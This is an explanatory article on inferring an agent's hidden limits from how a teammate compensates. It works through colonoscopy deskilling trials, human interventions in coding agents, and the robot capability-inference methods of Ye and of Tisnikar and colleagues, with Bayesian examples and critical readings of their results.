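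Even if the software was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on such systems become less motivated and less focused when they work without them. A doctor who searches less carefully finds fewer adenomas, but she might find as many as before if she searched as carefully as she used to.

A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with detection software, and measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent after its removal. After adjustment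 for differences between the doctors, but not between their patients, the odds of finding such a polyp were about the same after removal as at the start. The six experienced doctors had rates of 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after, with no significant change.

This trial measured unaided performance after the software was removed, so the software could not directly mask it. But every doctor went through the phases in the same order. On average, the inexperienced doctors' third phase came about 17 months after their first, and practice in between could have offset a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the third phase.

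The Norwegian results are compatible with no loss of unaided detection, but also with a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and third phases runs from 0.76 to 1.12. An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the one in Poland. Both studies are therefore compatible with a modest loss.

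### When people help AI agents

People can compensate for AI systems too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. It reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes.

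Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that these tasks "required" at least one intervention. OpenAI also wrote that agents still require significant human steering, but its figure counts tasks that *involved* an intervention. A researcher might have rescued a stuck agent, saved it an hour, or changed her mind about what she wanted. The agent would have failed without her only in the first case.

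Suppose that agents completed 100 tasks, 55 of them with an intervention. Had they worked alone throughout, they might have completed anywhere from 45 to all 100. The figures don't narrow that range, because nobody withheld help from a comparable set of tasks. The figures also exclude failed tasks in which an intervention sent the agent in the wrong direction. Letting agents work on a random selection of tasks without interventions would give an estimate of what they can do alone, as the control group did for the medical students.

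## Inferring a limit from the way the teammate compensates

If a teammate adapts to the target agent's limit, the teammate's actions are evidence of that limit, even when the target agent's actions look normal. Suppose two robots are carrying a beam down a corridor that bends at the far end. For the first few metres, the target agent goes straight whether or not it can turn. If it can't turn, the teammate has to line up the beam early, so it swings wide at the start with a probability of 0.8. If the target agent can turn, that probability is 0.1. The observer initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the target agent being unable to turn.

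The target agent goes straight. It was certain to do so in either case, so the probability stays at 0.2. The teammate swings wide, and Bayes' theorem then gives:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67

If the teammate had not swung wide, the probability would have fallen to about 0.05.

This calculation assumes that every teammate knows whether its partner can turn. Suppose only half of them know about the limit, and the rest treat a partner that cannot turn like one that can. The probability of swinging wide next to a partner that cannot turn is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the observer's probability that the partner cannot turn rises to 0.53 instead of 0.67. If no teammate knew, it would stay at 0.2. A teammate that has been wrongly told its partner cannot turn will also swing wide, so its action is evidence only of what it believes.

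Nguyen, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to safety. Their method infers constraints from other agents' actions, which a safety filter has already adjusted, so agents can learn about a danger from one another without a resource-intensive communication channel. In the beam case, the observer wants to learn about a partner's limits, and Ye and colleagues calculate figures like 0.8 and 0.1 from a model of how the two agents choose together.

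### Two choices that depend on each other

The model starts from a score, Q_c(s, a, b), which measures how good it is for the carry if a target agent with capability profile c takes action a and the teammate takes action b in state s. The score includes the value of continuing from wherever that step leaves the beam. Both agents want the carry to succeed, so they share this score.

Suppose the beam has now reached the bend, and the scores for the next step are:

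| | Teammate stays tight | Teammate swings wide |
|---|---|---|
| **Target agent turns** | 1 | 0 |
| **Target agent goes straight** | 0 | 0.8 |

The beam gets round best if the target agent turns and the teammate stays close to the inside wall. If the target agent goes straight, the teammate can still bring the beam round by swinging wide. The other two combinations fail.

Both agents follow the same kind of soft choice rule as the walkers looking for lunch. Each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(expected score / τ), where τ is the agent's *temperature*. A higher temperature makes its choices more random. Here, τ is 0.5 for both agents.

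If the target agent cannot turn, it goes straight. Staying tight is then worth 0 to the teammate and swinging wide is worth 0.8, so the teammate swings wide with probability e^1.6 / (1 + e^1.6) ≈ 0.83.

If the target agent can turn, neither agent's choice can be worked out on its own. Staying tight is a good idea only if the target agent is likely to turn, and turning is a good idea only if the teammate is likely to stay tight. Ye and colleagues solve this by repetition:

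1. Both agents start by choosing at random. With a half chance that the target agent turns, staying tight is worth 0.5 and swinging wide 0.4. The soft rule gives staying tight a probability of 0.55.
2. The algorithm moves the teammate only halfway towards this answer, on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the updates stable. The probability becomes about 0.52.
3. The algorithm updates the target agent in the same way, using the teammate's new probability. The target agent now turns with a probability of 0.54.
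4. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds, and each agent then makes one last soft response to the other.

In this example, the probability that the target agent turns and the probability that the teammate stays tight both settle at about 0.75. Economists call such a pair of mutually consistent soft choices a *quantal response equilibrium*.

Suppose the observer sees the target agent go straight and the teammate swing wide. The probability of this pair of actions is 1 × 0.83 = 0.83 if the target agent cannot turn, and 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06 if it can. The evidence favours the limit by about 13 to 1. If the prior probability of the limit is 0.2, the target agent's action alone would raise it to 0.5, and the two actions together raise it to 0.77.

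In general, with p(a) for the target agent's choice rule and q(b) for the teammate's, the two rules are:

- p(a) is proportional to exp(average of Q_c(s, a, b) over the teammate's choices / τ₁), for actions a in A(s, c), and zero for all others.
- q(b) is proportional to exp(average of Q_c(s, a, b) over the target agent's choices / τ₂).

The agents' choice rules jointly maximise a single objective, the average score minus a penalty for each agent. The penalty is the agent's temperature times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its choice rule and a uniform choice among its available actions. An agent therefore departs from random choice only as far as the gain in score justifies it.

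The profile c appears directly in the target agent's rule because it determines which actions are available. It affects the teammate's rule indirectly, through the target agent's behaviour and the score, which is how the model represents compensation.

### From predictions to a belief and a plan

For each profile, the observer calculates how probable all the recorded actions would be. It doesn't know the agents' temperatures, so in the rod setting it tries seven values for each agent, from 0.001 to 0.1. That makes 49 pairs. The likelihood of profile c is:

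Σ over temperature pairs of [ prior of the pair × Π over all recorded steps of p(a) × q(b) ]

The observer multiplies the probabilities of all the steps under each pair of temperatures before adding the results across pairs. If it added across pairs at each step instead, it could explain one odd step by assuming a careless teammate and the next by assuming a careful one. With the multiplication first, it can't dismiss a teammate as erratic for swinging wide in the eighth carry after steering precisely in the first seven.

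Bayes' theorem turns these likelihoods into a posterior over the profiles, which Ye and colleagues call the belief. The observer then takes over the teammate's end of the beam and uses the belief to plan.

The planner samples possible sequences of the observer's next actions. It simulates each one, predicting how the target agent would respond if limited to the actions that the inferred profile allows. It keeps the sequences that make the most progress towards the goal, samples new ones near them, and repeats. This search is called the cross-entropy method. The observer carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from where the beam ends up. The planner considers several profiles from the belief for the rod and the fixed arms, but only the most probable one for the arms on mobile bases.

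### What the learned networks replace

An exact calculation must solve the two choice rules for every profile at every recorded state. Ye and colleagues found that this took too much computation, so they trained neural networks on simulated carries in which they knew the target agent's profile. The networks replace more of the calculation in some settings than in others.

In the rod setting, a network trained on 98,304 simulated examples predicts the expected value of each of 64 pushing directions for each agent. The observer then applies the soft choice rule to these values and explicitly calculates the likelihood of the recorded pushes. The calculation mixes in a uniform distribution with a weight of 0.02, which keeps the probability of each direction at or above about 0.0003, so that one unusual push doesn't rule out a good candidate.

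For the fixed arms, the network directly scores how well a candidate profile explains each step, given the state, both agents' actions and the resulting motion. The observer adds these scores over all the steps. A separate check removes any profile whose joint limits the recorded motion would have violated, and a prior favours profiles with fewer restrictions.

For the mobile arms, a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary) scores each demonstration as a whole. It scores the arm's limits and the base's limits separately, then combines the scores. Ye and colleagues trained it on 25 capability cases and validated it on three more, although the observer has to choose among 475 profiles.

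In the two arm settings, the resulting belief is a true posterior only to the extent that the learned scores match the log-likelihoods they replace. The published tests measure whether the inferred profile is correct, but not whether profiles given a belief of 0.9 are correct nine times out of ten.

### Three ways of carrying

| | Rod in a plane | Fixed arms | Arms on mobile bases |
|---|---|---|---|
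| Candidate profiles | 2,665 | 172 | 475 |
| Possible limits | One continuous range of pushing directions | Speed or range of up to two joints | One of 19 arm conditions with one of 25 base conditions |
| Actions per agent | 64 | 257 | 1,281 |
| What the network predicts | Values of actions | A score for each step | A score for each demonstration |

In every setting, the observer watches up to eight carries without obstacles. Ye and colleagues chose the tasks to require a range of movements, so that different limits could affect the behaviour. The fixed arms perform six different beam motions. The mobile arms perform eight carries with 100 recorded steps in total. In six of them the bases stand still while the arms move, and in the other two the arms hold still while the bases move.

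An observer that follows its future partner through an ordinary working day would rarely see such a useful selection of carries. If all eight had gone straight along the same corridor, many of the limits would not have affected them.

### How large the errors were

Ye and colleagues measure accuracy with the normalised Hamming distance, which is the share of yes-or-no entries that differ between the true profile and the inferred one. For the rod, each entry records whether the target agent can push in one of 72 directions, and for the fixed arms, whether one of the 18 possible restrictions is present.

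The comparison includes a version of the method that Ye and colleagues retrained without the teammate's actions. It also includes Tisnikar and colleagues' CE-CM-Div, which simulates the trajectories each profile could produce and compares them with the recorded one.

| Setting and method | 1 carry | 2 carries | 4 carries | 8 carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod: both agents' actions | 0.058 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
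| Rod: target agent's actions only | 0.104 | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Rod: CE-CM-Div | 0.304 | 0.340 | 0.348 | 0.302 |
| Fixed arms: both agents' actions | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Fixed arms: target agent's actions only | 0.068 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.043 |
| Fixed arms: CE-CM-Div | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Mobile arms: both agents' actions | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| Mobile arms: target agent's actions only | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.090 | 0.042 |
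| Mobile arms: CE-CM-Div | 0.306 | 0.278 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The numbers for the fixed arms are easy to misread because nearly all the entries are "no". The three test cases are a slow first joint, a third joint that has lost the lower part of its range, and an arm with both faults. Each case has 18 entries, and only four of the 54 in total are "yes". One wrong entry is an error of 0.019, and an observer who always answered "no restriction" would get four wrong, an error of 0.074. These two error figures are calculated from the entry counts, not reported in the paper.

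CE-CM-Div therefore scored the same as someone who never looked at the recordings. Other answers could also produce 0.074, but the score is not evidence that the method learned anything useful about the fixed arms. The full method's 0.019 means that it usually got all but one of the 54 entries right. Missing one of the two faults in the third case would produce that error, and could matter a great deal to the planner.

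For the rod, the target agent can push only within a range of 30, 45 or 65 degrees, so answering "no" for every direction would give a baseline error of about 0.13. CE-CM-Div had a higher error than that at every number of demonstrations.

All three test ranges for the rod are centred on the same direction and differ only in width. For the fixed arms, the third case combines the faults of the other two, so only two of the 18 restrictions occur in the test. The results show that the method can find these two faults, but provide little evidence about the other 16. A fault in a wrist joint might affect the teammate much less than one in the first joint.

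### What the teammate's actions added

Comparing the two versions of Ye and colleagues' method is the most direct test of the idea that compensation reveals limits. In the rod setting, including the teammate's actions made a large difference when there was little data. With two carries, it reduced the error from 0.031 to 0.003, which the target agent's actions alone reached only with four carries. By eight carries, the target agent's actions were enough on their own. The full method's error of 0.002 corresponds to one wrong entry among the 648 from three cases and three repetitions, so its apparent disadvantage at eight carries is not meaningful.

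In the rod setting, the teammate's actions therefore reduced the amount of data needed to identify the limit, but they weren't necessary. If the target agent pushes in many directions within its range and never outside it, an observer can eventually infer the range from its actions alone.

For the fixed arms, a gap remained between the versions with and without the teammate's actions. Without them, the error was 0.037 after two carries and 0.043 after eight, about two wrong entries in 54 instead of one. For the mobile arms, the two versions differed by 0.011 after one carry, much less than the standard errors. After eight carries, the error was 0.042 without the teammate's actions and 0.009 with them.

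One explanation for the gap is that some limits of jointed arms hardly affect the target agent's own commands but change what the teammate has to do. Another is that the networks trained on only one agent's actions did not learn to use all the information in those actions. The results are consistent with both explanations. Calculating the likelihoods exactly on a smaller version of the arm problem would distinguish them, because it would show whether two profiles predict the same behaviour from the target agent.

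The comparison with CE-CM-Div is weaker evidence about compensation, because most of the improvement over it came without the teammate's actions. After one rod carry, for example, the error fell from 0.304 with CE-CM-Div to 0.104 with the target agent's actions alone, and adding the teammate's actions lowered it by only another 0.046. Tisnikar and colleagues designed CE-CM-Div to work from recorded states, and it was given no actions here, so it differs from the other two methods in both procedure and input. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that few existing methods can be compared directly with theirs, because most describe capability differently or use different observations.

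### Carrying the beam past obstacles

The observer then had to use what it had inferred from eight carries. In each setting, Ye and colleagues tested three limits on three new tasks with obstacles, using three random seeds for each combination, which gave 27 trials per method. Each trial allowed one attempt, and they counted every trial. The numbers in brackets below are successful trials, calculated from the published percentages.

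| What guides the observer | Rod | Fixed arms | Mobile arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true limits (the "oracle") | 96.3% (26) | 88.9% (24) | 70.4% (19) |
| Limits inferred by the full method | 92.6% (25) | 85.2% (23) | 63.0% (17) |
| Limits inferred by CE-CM-Div | 55.6% (15) | 44.4% (12) | 37.0% (10) |
| No information about this target agent | 51.9% (14) | 0% (0) | 25.9% (7) |
| Copying the recorded teammate | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

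The full method came within one trial of the oracle for the rod and the fixed arms, and within two for the mobile arms. With so few trials, covering only three different limits, these differences could easily be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the method's much larger advantage over the other methods.

The planner that knew nothing about the target agent succeeded in all nine rod trials without obstacles but in only 14 of 27 with obstacles. The rod's limits made little difference to success until the direct path was blocked. Obstacles hurt copying even more. Without obstacles, it succeeded in six of nine trials with the rod, two of nine with the fixed arms and six of nine with the mobile arms, but it failed in all 81 trials with obstacles.

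The uninformed planner's zero successes with fixed arms may overstate the value of the inference. In the other two settings, this planner assumed one standard profile, which for the rod meant no limits. For the fixed arms, it planned with the prior over all 172 profiles and failed even without obstacles. CE-CM-Div, whose error matched that of always answering "no restriction", succeeded in 12 of the 27 obstacle trials. If that was its answer, assuming a healthy partner works much better than the uninformed planner did, and the value of the inference is closer to the difference between 12 and 23 successes than between 0 and 23.

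The oracle knew the limits exactly but still failed in eight of the 27 mobile trials, so a better estimate of them could not have prevented those failures. One likely cause is that the planner considered only four sequences at each step in that setting, compared with 64 in each of three rounds for the rod. The carries were also slow. Ye and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the number of actions in a reference solution by the number the pair used, and scored failures as zero. The oracle averaged 31.3 per cent for the fixed arms with obstacles, and the full method 31.1 per cent.

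They did not report how well the observer would have done with limits inferred from the target agent's actions alone. The ablation therefore shows that the teammate's actions improved the estimate, but not how many extra beams reached the goal as a result.

### If the teammate does not know about the limit

In these simulations, the teammate's choice rule uses the target agent's true profile, so the teammate behaves as if it knew exactly which movements the target can make in every posture. A new teammate would not know this, and a long-standing one might not have noticed that a joint had recently worn out.

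Suppose the teammate in the corridor doesn't know that its partner cannot turn, so it treats the partner as healthy and stays tight. An observer who assumes that the teammate would know about any limit will lower the probability of one from 0.2 to 0.05, and to about 0.01 after a second carry like this. The probability should stay at 0.2, because an uninformed teammate's behaviour doesn't depend on whether its partner has a limit.

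The observer could guard against this error by treating the teammate's knowledge as another unknown, as the rod calculation does with temperature. It would then calculate the likelihoods for a teammate that knows and for one that doesn't, and add them with suitable weights. This weakens the evidence when the teammate does know. In the first example, uncertainty about the teammate's knowledge reduced the posterior from 0.67 to 0.53.

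The simulated agents also compensate in advance, based on what each expects from the other. An observer that assumes this might misread a controller that has no information about the limit and corrects the beam only after it drifts.

### If the agents choose in some other way

There is some evidence that people who are physically connected to a partner choose softly. In *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*, Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021) seated people in pairs and gave each person a robotic handle to push forwards. The handle resisted with a force that depended on both players' sideways positions. The forces formed three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

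Perfect choosers would behave the same way in all three versions, but soft choosers would vary because the versions differ in how much the first player loses by failing to defect. The first player defected more reliably when the loss was greater, and the second player, whose forces followed the same pattern throughout, did not change. This supports the general form of the choice rule. But the players had conflicting interests and neither had a physical limit, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a partner who can't do something.

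The model fitted better when Lindig-León and colleagues replaced the uniform starting point with each player's initial tendencies. The first players mostly stayed near the centre of the workspace and seldom went into the corners. The beam study's version of the rule doesn't include such tendencies, since it assumes that an agent with nothing to gain would use all its available actions equally. An observer who applied it to these players could conclude that they avoided the corners because they couldn't reach them.

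Allowing for every possible kind of error does not solve the problem. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that if the errors can have a different distribution for each action, the theory can fit any behaviour in any game of simultaneous choices. Suppose option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 3, but an agent chooses A nine times out of ten. Errors that average zero could produce this if the agent overrates A by 3 nine times out of ten and underrates it by 27 the rest of the time. With errors this flexible, an observer can always explain why an agent neglects a better option without inferring a limit.

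The exponential rule excludes most such patterns because a single temperature determines how often the agent makes each kind of mistake. Haile and colleagues note that this can be a strong restriction when there are more than two actions. The restriction makes it possible to infer a limit, but the inference is only as trustworthy as the assumption about mistakes.

A pair of agents may also settle into a habit that the calculation doesn't predict. In the example of the bend, suppose both agents have a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.5. A pair that can turn now has two stable patterns, in which neither agent would gain by changing alone. In the first, the target agent turns and the teammate stays tight. In the second, the target agent goes straight and the teammate swings wide. The algorithm starts from random choices and arrives at the first pattern, so it gives the second a probability of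 about two in a billion. An observer who watched such a pair use the second pattern would be almost certain, wrongly, that the target agent could not turn.

### Testing a method on data from its own model

None of these problems could appear in the beam experiments, because Ye and colleagues generated the demonstrations with the same behaviour model they used for inference. Researchers who reconstruct causes from measurements call this an *inverse crime*. In *The inverse crime*, Wirgin (2004) traces the term to a textbook by Colton and Kress, who warned that such tests make the reconstruction trivial.

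Such a test can miss an error in the observer's model. Suppose a measurement equals x + 0.5x², where x is unknown, but the observer models it as equal to x. If the observer tests the model on data it generated with that same model, every estimate will be exact. On a real measurement with x = 0.4, the estimate will be 0.48, which is 20 per cent too high, and a more precise instrument won't correct the error.

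Wirgin nevertheless defends the practice, because it can show that a problem has more than one solution. In the paper's example, an observer tries to locate a mirror from a single reflected wave. Even with the correct model, infinitely many positions, each half a wavelength from the next, produce the same reading. A second measurement at a different frequency can identify the right one.

The beam results can be read in the same way. The remaining errors are more informative than the high success rates, which do not show that the method would work with people or with robots that use other controllers. With fixed arms, the observer had the right behaviour model and eight varied carries, but still got about one entry in 54 wrong. A wrong behaviour model can't explain these errors, so the cause must lie in the learned approximation, the amount of data or the choice of tasks.

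In other fields, researchers test their methods on data from a slightly different model than the one that produced the training data. *AdjointFlow* (2026) describes a method for reconstructing objects from scattered waves. Its training data came from one numerical approximation of the waves, and some of its test data came from coarser ones. An equivalent test for the beam would keep the trained networks and replace the simulated teammate with one that follows another choice rule, or with a person.

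### If the true limit is not on the list

The observer also knows the goal of each carry, sees every state and action, and has an exact model of how the beam moves. Ye and colleagues made these assumptions to study the inference without other sources of uncertainty. On a real floor, friction could make the beam drift to one side, causing the teammate to steer wide, and the observer might attribute the wide steering to the teammate's partner.

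The list of profiles is just as important. For the fixed arms, it includes only one severity for each fault and at most two faults at once. It therefore has no exact match for a joint half as worn as the listed fault, or for an arm with any of the 816 possible combinations of three of the 18 restrictions.

The observer's beliefs in the listed profiles always add up to 1, so it will still name one of them when the true profile is missing. More recordings may make it more confident in a wrong profile if that profile fits a little better than the rest. The check against the recorded motion can sometimes reveal the problem. If it rejects all 172 profiles, the observer knows that it needs a longer list.

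## When the same abilities allow several ways of acting

Even if the true profile is on the observer's list, the observer may reject it because the agent did something unexpected. One profile usually permits many behaviours, so a wrong prediction doesn't show that the profile is wrong.

Suppose two cooks can make a salad in ten equally good ways, which differ in who does what and in which order. An observer has the correct profile of one cook, simulates one of these ways and compares it with what the pair did. If the pair is equally likely to choose any of the ten, the simulation will match only one time in ten, so an observer that rejects a profile after any mismatch will reject the correct one nine times in ten.

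Tisnikar and colleagues developed two methods for estimating a partner's abilities. CE-CM (Capability Estimation via Contextual Models) compares the record with one simulated plan for each profile, and CE-CM-Div compares it with many.

### Missing abilities as actions that change nothing

In the study, the target agent is the robot's partner, either a person or a program that stands in for one. Each profile lists every ability as 1 if the partner has it and 0 if not. The household task has 20 abilities, such as entering the bedroom or putting something down there, so there are about a million possible profiles. The kitchen task has 10 abilities and 1,024 possible profiles.

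Each change of state requires certain abilities. If action a would turn state s into state s′, then for a partner with profile c:

- The next state is s′ if c has a 1 for every ability the change requires.
- The next state is s, as before, if any of them is 0.

A person who can't put things down in the bedroom can still choose to put a blanket down there, but it stays in her hands. Tisnikar and colleagues keep such actions among her choices because an ability can depend on the object and the room. She may be able to put the same blanket down in the living room.

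### Simulating instead of calculating

To apply Bayes' theorem directly, the robot would need the probability of the observed trajectory under every profile. Tisnikar and colleagues consider this impractical because it means solving a planning problem for each profile. They instead use *approximate Bayesian computation*, which replaces the calculation with simulated trials.

The damaged joint from the first section shows why this works. If we simulate 1,000 arms with the same probabilities as before, about 200 are damaged, and all of these keep the joint above the angle at which a damaged joint stops. About 800 are undamaged, and 480 of these do too. Of the 680 simulations that match the observation, 200 have a damaged arm, which gives a probability of 0.29, the same as Bayes' theorem gave.

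A long trajectory will almost never match a simulated one exactly, so the observer keeps every simulation that falls within a set distance of the record. This makes the result approximate.

Tisnikar, Canal and Leonetti (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference of Human Capabilities from Passive Observations*, had already used this procedure in a method called CAMO. It inferred continuous physical quantities by watching passively. CE-CM estimates yes-or-no abilities instead, and its robot takes part in the work and uses each estimate to plan the next task:

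1. After a task, the robot samples 500 profiles. In the household setting, each ability is present in a sample with a probability of 0.8.
2. For each profile, a planner works out how the pair would do the task if the partner had those abilities.
3. The robot keeps the profile if the planned sequence of states is close enough to the observed one.
4. It adds the kept profiles to those from earlier tasks and calculates, for each ability, the share of kept profiles that include it.
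5. It counts an ability as present if this share is above 0.5. It then plans the next task for both agents but carries out only its own part.

### One round by hand

Suppose a person and a robot have to take a plate to the kitchen and a blanket to the bedroom. The person takes the plate and the robot takes the blanket. Three of the person's abilities are in doubt: carrying plates, entering the bedroom and putting things down there. The planner assumes she takes every object she can deliver.

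In the household setting, the distance between two trajectories is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of facts they share divided by the number that appear in either. For this example, each trajectory consists of only two facts: who took the plate and who took the blanket. If a simulated person takes both, the trajectories share one fact out of three, so the distance is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. The robot keeps a profile if the distance is below 0.24, the threshold in the study. It samples six profiles:

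| Carries plates | Enters bedroom | Puts things down there | Simulated plan | Distance | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Person takes both | 0.67 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Person takes plate, robot takes blanket | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Person takes plate, robot takes blanket | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Robot takes plate, person takes blanket | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Person takes plate, robot takes blanket | 0 | Yes |
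| 0 | 1 | 0 | Robot takes both | 0.67 | No |

All three kept profiles include carrying plates (a share of 1), two include entering the bedroom (0.67), and one includes putting things down there (0.33). The robot therefore concludes that she can carry plates and enter the bedroom but can't put things down in it.

Another six samples might have led to a different conclusion, because the evidence shows only that she lacks at least one of the two bedroom abilities. With very many samples, each of these abilities would have a share of 0.16 / 0.36 ≈ 0.44, and the robot would conclude that she lacks both, although the probability that she does is only 0.04 / 0.36 ≈ 0.11. By averaging each ability separately, the robot loses the information that one missing ability is enough to explain what happened. This doesn't affect who should deliver blankets, but the robot would also stop expecting her to fetch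 things from the bedroom.

Averaging can still lead the robot to the true profile when the samples don't include it, because the robot decides each entry separately. Five hundred samples from a million profiles will often miss the true one.

CE-CM also departs from Bayes' theorem in how it combines tasks. Under the theorem, a profile has to explain all the tasks, whereas CE-CM pools the profiles that explain each task on its own. Suppose five tasks contribute equally many kept profiles, and only one of the tasks shows that she can't put things down in the bedroom. None of the profiles kept from that task include the ability, but about 80 per cent of those from the other four do, because the robot samples from the same prior each time. The overall share is 4 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.64, so the robot counts the ability as present. But pooling also means that one odd performance can't permanently rule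 out a profile, and the estimate can recover when abilities change. When Tisnikar and colleagues switched the partner's profile after five tasks, the error fell again to about 0.1.

### Accepting any of several plans

CE-CM-Div changes only the test for keeping a profile. Its planner produces a set of different plans for each profile, and the robot keeps the profile if any of them is close enough to the record. With L for the distance and ε for the threshold, the rules are:

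- CE-CM keeps c if L(the plan for c, the record) < ε.
- CE-CM-Div keeps c if the smallest L(plan, record) among all the plans for c is at most ε.

Tisnikar and colleagues find the plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible action sequences as a branching tree and spends more time on promising branches. They take up to 50 plans from the tree, leaving out any that share too many states with those already chosen.

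In the salad example, simulating five of the ten ways would keep the correct profile half the time, and simulating all ten would keep it every time. But simulating more ways also makes wrong profiles easier to keep. Suppose the cook can chop, and four of the ten ways leave the chopping to her partner. A profile on which she can't chop allows only those four. If the pair happens to use one of them, simulating all four would keep this wrong profile too.

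| What the observer simulates | Chance of keeping "can chop" | Chance of keeping "cannot chop" |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, chosen at random | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Every possible plan | 1 | 1 |

An observer that simulates every plan keeps both profiles, so it learns nothing from this salad about whether the cook can chop. Bayes' theorem would favour "cannot chop" by 2.5 to 1, because a cook who could chop would often have done so. That is misleading about this cook, but over many cooks, not chopping is evidence of being unable to, and a test that checks only whether any plan matches discards that evidence.

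A partner with more abilities can usually do whatever a partner with fewer can, so the more plans the observer simulates, the harder it becomes to reject the profile with every ability. If the observer simulated every possible plan, including bad ones, it would learn only that the partner has at least the abilities its behaviour required.

The observer could preserve the evidence by drawing one plan at random for each sampled profile, so that profiles without chopping would survive 2.5 times as often as those with it. But most simulations would then fail to match, so the observer would need to run many more. Tisnikar and colleagues instead adjusted how different the plans had to be. They got the best estimates with a moderate requirement. A weak one left gaps in the range of behaviour the plans covered, and a strict one removed useful plans.

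### How well the estimates matched

TidyUP, the household test, is a simulated flat with five rooms, where a person and a robot clean and put away a plate, a bowl, a toothbrush and a blanket. Handling a plate or bowl counts as 1 for the person and 4 for the robot, and plans with lower totals are better. An able person would make the plan worse by leaving the plate to the robot, so leaving it is good evidence that the person's abilities are limited. Handling the blanket counts as 1 for either of them, so it matters much less who carries it.

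Tisnikar and colleagues tested CE-CM on two simulated people over 20 runs of five tasks. One could go anywhere but could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The other could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. After five tasks, CE-CM's error (the share of wrong entries) was close to zero for both. For the more able person, though, an observer who assumed full ability would have had only 2 of the 20 entries wrong, an error of 0.1. The simulated people also planned with the same kind of model and the same costs as the robot, so this test has the same weakness as the beam experiments.

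The kitchen test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks fetch ingredients, chop them, put them on a plate and deliver the dish. Three layouts and three recipes make nine tasks. Tisnikar and colleagues simulated three types of partner: one that couldn't handle vegetables, one that couldn't cut or deliver, and one that couldn't handle plates or deliver. After five tasks, CE-CM's error was between 0.18 and 0.20, or about two wrong entries out of ten.

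The researchers then recruited 15 people, who each played 15 rounds with a computer-controlled assistant, producing 225 trajectories, 75 for each type. The game blocked the abilities that a type lacked and listed them on the screen, so the researchers knew each player's true profile. The table compares the errors with those from two ways of answering without watching anyone. The last column is calculated from the list of abilities.

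| What the player couldn't do | CE-CM | CE-CM-Div | Flipping a coin for each ability | Assuming full ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The range in the second row depends on whether "cannot cut" includes the separate entries for the two knives.

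CE-CM did about as well as a coin flip for two of the types and much worse for the third. It typically kept fewer than ten profiles per task, and often had nothing to update its estimate with. Even with the correct profile, the planner's single plan usually differed from what the player did. CE-CM-Div had kept 120 to 175 profiles after five tasks, and its errors were well below 0.5.

This improvement is good evidence that a robot should allow for several ways of acting, but much weaker evidence that the robot learned what the players could do. Assuming full ability without ever watching the players would have given about the same error for those who couldn't handle vegetables or plates. On the robot arms, too, CE-CM-Div scored no better than always answering "no restriction".

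Two methods with the same share of wrong entries can still make different mistakes. An observer who assumes full ability misses every limit, while CE-CM-Div may find some real limits and report others that do not exist. This measure counts a missed limit and a false one equally, although they affect the robot's plans differently.

The 225 trajectories are also weaker evidence than 225 independent ones would be, because they come from only 15 people, whose habits may carry over from round to round. All the players used the same strategy for a lettuce and onion salad on one layout, but their strategies differed widely in some tasks that added tomato.

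### Knowing what a partner can do but not what it will do

A better estimate of ability should improve teamwork. Tisnikar and colleagues measured teamwork by how often the robot's plan gave the partner an impossible task and how often the partner had to correct the robot because their plans conflicted.

In the simulated kitchen, CE-CM substantially reduced impossible assignments for all three types of partner. On four tasks it had not learned from, it also planned a higher proportion of feasible actions than a robot that assumed full ability. The two robots used different planners, so some of the gain may not come from the estimates.

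The rate of corrections hardly changed for two types of partner and fell only modestly for the third, because different plans can have the same score. Each step subtracts 0.1, each correct chop adds 0.5 and the right dish adds 1, so chopping the lettuce first scores the same as chopping the tomato first if both plans take the same number of steps. A robot that knows its partner can't deliver will plan to deliver the dish itself, but it still doesn't know which vegetable its partner will reach for first.

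In the household, some plans had lower costs than others, and corrections fell from about 75 per cent of actions to below 30 per cent with the more able person and below 5 per cent with the less able one. The two agents' plans overlapped by just over 75 per cent for the more able person and more than 95 per cent for the less able one. One likely reason is that a person with fewer abilities has fewer ways of acting. In some of the remaining corrections, the agents agreed on who should do a chore but not on when.

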